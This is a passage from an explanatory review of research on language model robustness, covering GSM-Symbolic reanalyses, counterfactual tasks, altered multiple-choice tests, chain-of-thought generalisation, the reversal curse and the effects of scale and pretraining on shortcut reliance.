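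Ivanova and colleagues also questioned whether the variants were as easy as the originals. The template for the toy question draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can never produce the original total of 62. To estimate the effect of the larger numbers, they measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different sizes. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's actual drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template, so they show that larger numbers could explain a drop but don't establish how much of it they explain.

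Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accepted that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a school problem solves it every time, apart from rare slips, so a model's success should not resemble a series of weighted coin tosses. A model that solved the original question should also solve every version in which only the names differ, but Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights did not. Larger numbers cannot explain that result, since only the names changed. But the inconsistency does not prove that the model relied on recall, because a model that reasons unreliably would also solve some versions of a problem and fail others, even if it had never seen the original.

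Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models instead of relying on the published averages. Their statistical method lets difficulty vary by template, so it compares variants with the question they came from. They found a significant difference for eight of the 20.

Długosz and colleagues then checked the size of the numbers with a simple measure of load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the integers in a question. The toy question has a load of log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62, or about 5.1. A variant with 60 blocks, 50 animals, 40 rings and a total of 300 has a load of about 7.6. Across the whole dataset, the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. When Długosz and colleagues corrected for load, the difference was no longer significant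 in four of the eight models.

The remaining differences had several possible causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it had trouble with calculation. A Gemma model with 2 billion weights recovered when prompted to list the given quantities before solving the problem. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than learned patterns, but the drop disappeared when they replaced the original prompt format with any of four alternatives.

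When Długosz and colleagues reworded the solved examples, Llama 3 8B no longer showed a drop in accuracy on the changed problems, partly because it did much worse overall and often returned nothing. The reanalysis weakens the 2024 claim, but it doesn't show how current models behave, because all 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights and none was recent.

### A clause that should change nothing

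The objections about sample size do not apply to the results on questions with an irrelevant clause added. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on these than on the original questions. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

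The loss of "up to 65%" in the abstract of *GSM-Symbolic* is in percentage points. Phi-3-mini lost the most, falling from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also gave models eight variants of the same question, worked out in full and without the extra clause. Accuracy hardly changed for the models that had done well on the ordinary questions, but some weaker models improved a great deal, and nobody has explained why.

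It is unclear how much of the loss was the models' fault, because a person who reads a word problem usually assumes that each detail is there for a reason. In another example, a customer buys 10 loaves and 10 muffins, and the question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models compared the cost of what the customer would keep. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the wording makes it easy to think the donation matters.

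*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a new one for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant.

On all 945 questions, the drop was close to the one Apple found. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The filter removed most of the effect even for GPT-4o, one of the three, which had lost 32 points in 2024.

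This is good evidence that ambiguity caused part of the original loss, but the filter may have removed too much. GPT-5.5 is a language model, and it may label a clause ambiguous for the same reason that other models act on it. In one rejected clause, the same bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season. Most readers would ignore this if the question were about the bags today. The accepted clauses include easy ones, such as that some of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls. A second model accepted 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drop on those questions was also indistinguishable from zero. That makes the result more convincing, though human judges would settle the matter better than either model.

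Neither Claude model clearly lost accuracy when the clause was irrelevant to the answer. But reasoning models still lose accuracy on longer misleading passages, as the NoisyBench results showed, so they may handle one irrelevant sentence in a school problem and still fail when given several pages of plausible but useless text.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Changing the numbers in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) instead changed the rules of the task. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because base 9 has no digit 9 and 7 + 2 requires a carry. Anyone who understands addition in general can do it in either base.

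They built 11 tasks this way and tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 on them. For addition, they used bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. For programming, they described a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. For chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether an opening was legal. Other tasks used English sentences with a different word order, retuned guitars, and logical arguments whose premises contradict common sense.

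A model might fail a changed problem because it ignored the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question that depends on the same rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. A model that answers it correctly has understood the rule, at least superficially.

The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the standard versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. The models can't have relied on recall alone, since a model that could only repeat stored answers would do no better than chance in base 9. The result doesn't show that the models reason differently from people, who would also be slower and less accurate in a base they seldom use. The four models date from 2023, and a reasoning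 model can write out many more steps to convert the numbers to base 10 and back.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and similar models depends on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even when probability has nothing to do with the task. For example, a model asked to reverse a list of words is more likely to succeed when the result is an ordinary sentence than when it is a jumble, although the procedure is the same. One would expect this of a system that was first trained to predict text. When McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, which was also trained to reason, they found the same dependence in a weaker form.

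### "None of the other answers"

*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) uses a change that suits nearly any multiple-choice question, including those without numbers to alter. It replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer recognise the right words from memory and has to reject all the other options.

They applied this to 13,346 questions from MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and to 950 previously unpublished university entrance questions in 11 subjects. Both sets exist in English and Spanish. The table gives the English results for six of their 16 models, with drops relative to the original score.

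| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, option replaced | Relative drop | Private test, original | Private test, option replaced | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% | 92% | 77% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70 billion weights | 72% | 60% | 17% | 60% | 54% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% | 85% | 69% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% | 87% | 53% | 39% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion weights | 78% | 30% | 62% | 75% | 41% | 45% |
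| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% | 72% | 14% | 81% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues call DeepSeek-R1 the most robust model because its score had the smallest relative drop when the questions were altered. But it scored much lower than o3-mini on the original questions, and o3-mini also did better on the altered ones. These two reasoning models had the smallest drops on MMLU in English, while how large a model was did not reliably predict how much its score fell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were almost equal on the original questions but 18 points apart on the altered ones.

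GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, so the model must have avoided the new option rather than merely failed to recall the answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to do this from its training text, because exam writers often include "None of the others" as an option but seldom make it the correct one. This shortcut resembles one found in SNLI, where the word "nobody" was a clue to contradiction. It also fits the finding of McCoy and colleagues that models do worse when the right answer is improbable. In each case the model may know a good deal about the subject and still choose the wrong option.

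The altered questions may also be harder for people. Someone who is unsure can often pick the most plausible option, but rejecting three options takes more knowledge. If a question asks for the best of several reasonable answers and the best one is gone, the next best may be defensible. Sánchez Salido and colleagues did not test people, and they did not ask the models for a chain of thought. Models such as o3-mini reason without being asked, so they could check each option, which the other models may not have done.

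The evidence for contamination is mixed. The average drop in English was 57% on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on the private questions, which is consistent with models having seen some of MMLU. But the tests contain different questions, so a difference in difficulty could also explain the gap. Sánchez Salido and colleagues add that the drops were larger in each test's original language, which models are more likely to have seen, but their own averages show the opposite. On MMLU, written in English, the drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private test, written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

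### Do the written steps generalise?

Reasoning models did better on most of these tests, so it matters whether the steps they write can solve a new kind of problem or only resemble solutions from training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that the steps work only for problems close to the training data. They trained models from scratch to know exactly what each one had seen.

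The problems use strings of letters and two operations. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A problem combines two operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. Models got 100% of the full solutions right when the test used the same combinations as the training data, but only 0.01% when it used a new combination of operations they had already seen.

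After training on every combination except the letter change applied twice, the models wrote the intermediate string correctly but got the final answer wrong almost every time. Zhao, Tan and colleagues explain that the models followed the most similar combination from training. In another test, models trained on one order of the two operations had to use the reverse order. They always gave the right answer but never wrote the required intermediate string. Zhao, Tan and colleagues count this as unfaithful reasoning, but the two operations give the same result in either order, so the models reached the answer by a valid route.

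They also offer a mathematical argument, in the form of an upper limit on the average error that a model makes on new problems:

error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2B × distance + a sampling term

B is the largest possible error on one problem. The distance is 0 when the new problems come from the same distribution as the training data and 1 when the two have nothing in common. Near 0, the limit guarantees that the model does about as well as it did in training. Once the distance reaches one half, the limit is at least B, so it no longer rules out any error and can't be used to predict whether a model will fail on unfamiliar problems.

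The experiments are better evidence than the limit, but mainly about small models with very narrow training. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and saw only a few combinations of letter operations, whereas GPT-5 and Claude models were trained on text covering a vast range of procedures and ways to combine them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, and report the same pattern, though these are still small by current standards. In their main experiments, the failure was also easy to fix. The models quickly learned to handle the unseen combinations when these made up about 0.015% of the additional training data.

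Newly generated puzzles test large reasoning models more directly, since no model can have memorised the solutions. *CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) gave 22 reasoning models puzzles about people whose clothes, music and other attributes change with each statement. For example, a statement might say that everyone wearing green socks now listens to electronic music. The model must then name one attribute of one person. Some statements affect that person and the others are distractions.

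When the puzzles grew from 20 statements to 50, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 99% to 98%. A Llama model with 70 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, fell from 89% to 66%, and Qwen3 with 8 billion weights fell from 71% to 40%. The strongest models also made more mistakes as the puzzles became more complicated, and with ten people and ten attributes, GPT-5 scored 82% and o3 scored 80%. Kaiser and colleagues limited each puzzle and its solution to 32,000 tokens, which may have cut some long solutions short. The results are weak evidence about recall, because the puzzles have no familiar version to compare them with. They do show that the best reasoning models of 2025 could follow dozens of unfamiliar steps almost without error, but made more mistakes when each step involved many people and conditions.

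## Can a model trained on "A is B" answer "B is A"?

The CogniLoad puzzles give a model every fact it needs in the prompt, but many other questions depend on facts it learned in training. Models can use these facts mainly in the order the training text stated them. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They taught GPT-3 that an invented person had directed a film, and it then could not name the film's director. The largest GPT-3 model failed as completely as one 500 times smaller.

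Newer models do much better on real facts. In 2026, GPT-5 did 9 points worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but only 2 points worse when it reasoned first. However, a Gemini model from 2025 still failed to reverse invented facts that it had seen in only one order, and reasoning only partly helped.

The reverse question is fair only if its answer follows from the original fact. "Dogs are a type of mammal" implies that mammals include dogs, but not that mammals are a type of dog. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "A is B" and "B is A" are only shorthand, and that simply swapping A and B may produce a statement the original fact does not support.

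### Three experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a name and a description that fits nobody else, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training text always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. It presented a further 30 in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts can be stated either way round. With 30 paraphrases of each fact, this made 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on these documents and asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The table gives the results for the version with 175 billion weights.

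| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zeros are harder to explain this way. A model might have learned a little about the reverse direction without giving the right answer, so Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They tested GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, training each size three times. None of the 12 runs showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one. A larger dataset of 40,000 documents did not help the smallest model either.

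The second experiment used real people. GPT-4 was asked to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film site IMDb, then given each parent's name and asked for a child. It named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son.

The abstract reports that GPT-4 answered the first kind of question 79% of the time and the second 33%, but these percentages have different bases. GPT-4 identified 1,573 of a possible 2,000 parents (79%), and the researchers asked the reverse question only about those 1,573. On the same pairs, the comparison is therefore 100% with 33%. The reverse question was also scored leniently, with a success counted if any of ten answers was right. Allowing several tries is reasonable because a parent may have other children, but a single answer was right 28% of the time.

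This experiment is weaker evidence than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private people, but Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were still much better at naming the parent than the child. The reverse question might also be harder just because it starts from an obscure name.

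In the third experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama 1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights on instructions that paired questions with answers. One dataset put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). Each had 1,100 questions, and for 1,000 of them the training text also showed the instruction being carried out. When tested on the other 100, all three models scored above 80% if the instruction had put the question first and below 7% if it had put the answer first. The few right answers in the answer-first condition were probably luck.

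### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The failure occurs only with facts a model learns in training. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about the invented celebrity into the prompt and asked for the reverse, every size of GPT-3 scored 100%, except that the smallest scored 96.7% on description-first facts. The smallest model, with 350 million weights, could therefore reverse facts in its prompt that the largest, with 175 billion, could not reverse after learning them in training.

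If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can find the description there and copy the name beside it. If the sentence was only in the training text, the model has to get from the description to the name through the small changes that training made to its weights. The models' success when prompted also rules out the explanation that they do not understand that a person who directed a film is the film's director. This distinguishes the reversal curse from word-order errors within a single input, such as concluding that the lawyer visited the doctors because the doctors visited the lawyer.

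### Why next-word training works in one direction

For a sentence in which a name A comes before a description B, next-word training raises the sum of two terms:

log P(A) + log P(B given A)

The first term rewards the model for producing the name at the start of a sentence, and the second rewards it for producing the description after the name. Answering a reversed question requires P(A given B), the probability of the name given the description, and neither term trains that directly.

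The missing probability does follow from the others by Bayes' rule:

P(A given B) = P(B given A) × P(A) ÷ (the sum of P(B given N) × P(N) over every name N)

Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and the model gives Daphne Barrington's description a probability of 0.5 after her name and almost 0 after any other. By Bayes' rule, she is then almost certainly the person described. So the information is in the model, but using it this way requires checking every name, and a network that has to write the name immediately doesn't do that. Berglund and colleagues suggest that each training step changes how the network represents A so that it includes information about B, but nothing in that step pushes it to change how it represents B.

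Grosse and colleagues (2023) found evidence that this also happens in ordinary pretraining. They estimated how much individual training texts influenced the output of models with up to 52 billion weights. Texts that contained A and B in the same order as the test had far more influence than texts with the order reversed.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* by keeping the invented celebrities and changing the training objective. GLM is a language model that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. Llama learns only by predicting the next word, so they developed a method called BICO for it. In about half of the training steps, BICO hides about 15% of the words and trains the model to predict them from the words on both sides. The other steps are ordinary next-word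 prediction. After training, the model reads from left to right as before. All the facts in the table had the name first.

| Model | Training objective | Asked for the description | Asked for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next word | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Filling blanks | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next word | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Filling blanks | 63.3% | 74.0% |
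| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next word | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | Next word | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

This is strong evidence that the objective matters, because the same network with the same facts went from zero to between 68% and 88%. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments, attributing the failures to reading order rather than a poor grasp of inverse relations. Forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical when the training text covered both orders.

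But the training objective is not the whole cause. When the training text put the description before the name and the test gave the name and asked for the description, neither filling blanks nor BICO significantly changed the share of exact answers. Lv and colleagues suspect that the models treat a name as having many possible descriptions, so they might answer "Who is Joe Biden?" with "an elderly man" as readily as "the American president". BICO's practical benefits were also small. A Llama model trained with BICO on ordinary school mathematics problems solved 6.5% of reversed ones, in which it had to work back from the answer to a missing number, compared with 5.3% after next-word training.

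### Why the name has to come first

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, also found that the order of name and description matters, but in a different way. They fine-tuned six open chat models on the invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions, which required a written answer, and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows results for two of the models. Scores on open questions measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response, so a wrong answer can earn a few points.

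| Model | Order in training | Open: describe the person | Open: name the person | Four options: description | Four options: name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | Name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | Description first | 5.8 | 94.2 | 24.2% | 22.3% |

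The models showed the reversal curse on open questions. When given four options, however, they could match a description to a name if the training text had put the name first. If the text had put the description first, they did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions they could answer without the options. Mistral, for example, gave the right name 94% of the time without options and 22% of the time with them.

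Lin and colleagues explain this by a tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down the most relevant fact before answering, the fact had a name as its subject at least 70% of the time, whichever order the training text had used. One model had learned that the composer of an underwater symphony is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given the description and four names, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the symphony and wrongly chose his name.

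They conclude that models do grasp that the name and the description belong together, and that the reversal curse is a failure to recall backwards. Their results support the second claim better than the first. A model given four names can recall what it learned about each and pick the one that fits, without having learned anything in the reverse direction. The models also cannot be relying only on which names and descriptions occurred together, because these occurred together just as often in the description-first text.

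Extending training on the description-first data from 3 passes to 20 left the scores near chance. Adding solved multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved only the answers about those people.

### Training on reversed and rewritten text

A simple remedy is to include both orders in the training text. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that collecting more text does not guarantee this, because common facts are likely to appear both ways but many facts appear only once, and so in one order. Some well-known text also has a fixed order. In March 2024, GPT-4 could say which line of the American national anthem follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but when given that next line and asked what comes before it, GPT-4 answered with the wrong line.

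Golovneva and colleagues' method, reverse training, trains the model on every text twice, once in normal order and once backwards. "Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Cruise", so ordinary next-word prediction also teaches the model to predict the son's name from the mother's. The reversed text keeps the words of each name in their usual order. On a task with made-up symbols, reversing every word gave 95.8% accuracy for two-word names but 2.0% for five-word names. Keeping the names intact gave 100% for both, compared with 0% for standard training.

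The method also worked on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Asked for a person's full name from all six details in a biography, a model with standard training scored 0% and one with reverse training scored 99%. Both scored 0% when given only the birth date. The name comes after all the other details in the reversed text, so the reverse-trained model seems to link it to all of them together rather than to each one separately.

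The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name a celebrity given the celebrity's parent. Compared with a standard model trained with the same amount of computation, reverse training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6% for a single answer, and from 3.9% to 10.4% when any of ten answers could be the correct one. Single-answer accuracy on the easier question of naming the parent fell from 1.6% to 0.8%. Models this small had learned few of these facts in either direction, so the experiment gives little evidence of what the method would do for a large one.

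Other remedies change the content of the training data without turning it backwards. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, report that their data recipe raised the score of a pretrained model with one billion weights on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. Another method is to put the whole dataset in a language model's prompt and have it write out what follows, including reversals, as new training text. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It helped with reversals of the facts they had rewritten, probably because the new text contained the answers to the test. On a second set of facts that they had not rewritten, it was no better than ordinary fine-tuning, so the model had learned additional facts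 without learning to reverse them.

### One fact or two?

If training with context on both sides gave a model a single fact it could use in either direction, the benefit should be more general. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for such a fact and found little sign of one.

They compared next-word prediction with two kinds of masked training. The first, BERT's original method, hides words and has the model restore them using the words on both sides. The second, for models that read from left to right, puts a copy of the sentence with some words masked before the complete sentence. If the name is masked in the copy, the model reads the description before it has to predict the name. During training, the models saw most facts in both directions, but the test facts only forwards. The model trained on next-word prediction scored near zero on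 the reversed test facts, so thousands of examples of other facts in both orders had not taught it to reverse a new one.

| Dataset | BERT's method | Masked copy before the sentence | Either method, never hiding the first name or term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

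The last column gives the clearest result. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training without ever hiding the item that a reversed question asks for, so the model never had to predict it from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. Seeing both sides of a sentence is therefore not enough. The model answers the reverse question only if its training has, in effect, already asked it. (The first two columns do not show which method is better in general. Except on the symbols, the researchers used BERT-Large for one and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights for the other.)

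Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the states inside the network when it recalled a fact and its reverse. If the model stored one two-way fact, the two states should be close together, but they were far apart. With the masked-copy method, a simple classifier could not distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between a fact and an unrelated one. With BERT's method, it confused the reverse with other facts about the same item. They conclude that the models stored two separate entries, one for each direction. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible, and the distances are averages over only 20 facts. Still, the finding fits the earlier result that rewritten data did not help with new facts.

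### Newer models and reasoning

The largest test on recent models uses real facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two people, places or other items. A direct question asks for the item that comes second in the article, and a reverse question asks for the first. One article mentions the band Love and Money and then the bassist Bobby Paterson, who helped form it, so the direct question asks for the bassist and the reverse question asks for the band. They tested 13 models and counted a fact as stored if the model could usually complete it when given the article's text up to that point.

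GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions. With reasoning, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap to 2 points.

The 9-point gap is much smaller than the 97-point gap between GPT-3's two scores on description-first facts, but the tests measure different things. Web text about Love and Money probably includes sentences that put Paterson first, so GPT-5 may have learned many of these facts in both orders. The small gap shows that the curse now has a limited effect on facts of the kind found in Wikipedia, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 can reverse a fact it has seen in only one order.

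Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the model had four options. They infer that models learn the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. The objection to Lin and colleagues' similar conclusion applies here too, since a model can check the options by recalling the link forwards from each one.

In a stricter test, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the invented celebrities, then asked it to name 30 of them from their descriptions. In training, it had seen these names only before the descriptions. The model failed after ordinary fine-tuning, even with 16 attempts. The researchers then trained it to reason about what it had learned, using worked examples and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

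This produced a measurable improvement, and a printed example shows how. Asked who had swum with the Kraken, the model went through the invented people one at a time. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and that Maxwell Alderwood wrote mysteries, and rejected each because the description did not match. Each check ran from name to description, the direction the model had learned. The model did in writing roughly what Bayes' rule requires, trying each name and keeping the one that made the description likely.

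The search often failed, so accuracy on a single attempt stayed low. The model sometimes recalled a description incorrectly while checking it, and it could not find a person whose name it never generated. For the model to generate the names at all, Chaudhry and colleagues had to add training examples that asked for a random name from the list of 120. Searching 120 names is practical, but searching every person mentioned on the web is not, unless the description narrows the field first. Reasoning worked much better on facts that the model could also reach by combining several others, which may partly explain why it helps more with real knowledge than with isolated invented facts.

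Even the trained reasoning model did worse than a model given the whole dataset in its prompt. So when a document states a rare fact in only one order, putting the document in the prompt is still more reliable than training on it.

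## Did scale or instruction tuning bring the gains?

Models grew larger in the same years that instruction tuning spread, so comparing a 2019 model with a 2023 one usually mixes the two changes. The experiments that come closest to separating them suggest that more weights and more pretraining text each made models rely less on shortcuts. Larger Llama and Mistral models also did better on ANLI than smaller ones, but size made no difference to the reversal curse in GPT-3. Instruction tuning made large models much better at answering without solved examples, but its effect on shortcuts varied, and some tuned models did worse on HANS than the models they were tuned from.

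### The comparison that would answer the question

A clean experiment would take one base model at several sizes, tune a copy of each on instructions, and give all the models the same prompts on a standard test and an altered version of it. If size brought the gains, the larger untuned models would do better on the altered test without doing worse on the standard one. If tuning brought them, each tuned model would do better than the untuned model of the same size. Both could be true, or tuning might help only above a certain size.

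Published experiments cover parts of this grid. Madaan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 at three sizes, but only as a base model. Mueller and colleagues compared PaLM with its tuned version, Flan-PaLM, but at only one size. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3 at many sizes in 2026, but only as a reasoning model. Meta and Alibaba release many of their models in both base and tuned form, so other researchers could test the remaining combinations.

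Comparisons across model families are harder to interpret, because the models differ in other ways too:

- Amount of text. According to estimates that Mueller and colleagues collected, Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens and Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. Llama 2 slightly outscored PaLM on HANS with an eighth of the weights, and the extra text may be the reason.
- Code in the training text, which may help a model keep track of sentence structure.
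- Solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 needed fifty to improve on ANLI, while the base models of 2024 needed one.
- Secrecy. OpenAI does not publish the size or training data of GPT-4. For the older GPT models, Mueller and colleagues relied partly on a web page that OpenAI later took down, and OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 from general use while they were still testing it.
- The way researchers adapt a model to the task. They usually add a new classifier to BERT, whereas GPT-3 answers by continuing a prompt.

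The last difference can matter a lot. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same RoBERTa network in two ways. The usual method put a small classifier with random starting weights on top of the network. The other added a phrase with a blank to the text, such as "This movie is ___", and trained the network to fill the blank with a word that stood for the label. Both methods adjusted all the weights and used the same training data.

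The two versions did about equally well on unaltered text. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, the usual method scored 80.6% and the blank-filling one 82.0%. When the questions contained misspellings chosen to mislead the model, the scores fell to 42.9% and 51.6%. Across three tasks and four kinds of altered text, the blank-filling version was about 8 points more accurate on average.

Raman and colleagues traced the advantage of blank-filling to pretraining. A network that had not been pretrained gained nothing from blank-filling, and adding new random weights to the blank-filling version sharply reduced its robustness. The choice of label words hardly mattered, since even "jack" and "jill" worked about as well. Some of the improvement between BERT and GPT-3 may therefore come from dropping the added classifier rather than from scale or instruction tuning.

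### Why pretraining helps

Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models resist a shortcut mainly by learning from the few training examples that contradict it. They counted 727 training pairs in MNLI, fewer than one in 500, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 such pairs, probably because the two teams matched words differently. Of the 364,000 question pairs in QQP, 247 use exactly the same words but differ in meaning.

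To test this explanation, Tu and colleagues removed the exceptions. They ranked MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise, deleted increasing numbers of pairs from the top of the list, and fine-tuned the models on the remaining data. For comparison, they deleted the same numbers of pairs at random.

Deleting training pairs at random left accuracy on HANS unchanged, while deleting the exceptions lowered it for every model. Once the targeted deletions reached 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, about the same as a network without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better. That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 exact exceptions, so the models had probably also learned from pairs with partial overlap.

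Pretraining therefore helped BERT avoid the word-overlap shortcut only when the training data contained exceptions to it. It let the network learn more from these rare examples, but learning from them took longer. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the data but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when the standard score levels off will therefore get a more brittle model.

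The same study includes a small-scale version of the size comparison. BERT-large has about three times as many weights as BERT-base, and RoBERTa learned from about ten times as much text as BERT. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, and the gap is calculated from the first two scores.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | Gap (points) | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 22.0 | 36.1% |
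| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 14.8 | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 13.3 | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 | 39.5% |

RoBERTa was pretrained on ten times as much text as BERT and scored higher on HANS, by 11.6 points at the smaller size and 5.7 at the larger one. Tripling the weights added 8.9 points to BERT's score and 3.0 to RoBERTa's. The extra text helped somewhat more than the extra weights, although RoBERTa's developers also changed other training settings. All four models were fine-tuned on the same MNLI examples, so better fine-tuning data cannot explain these differences.

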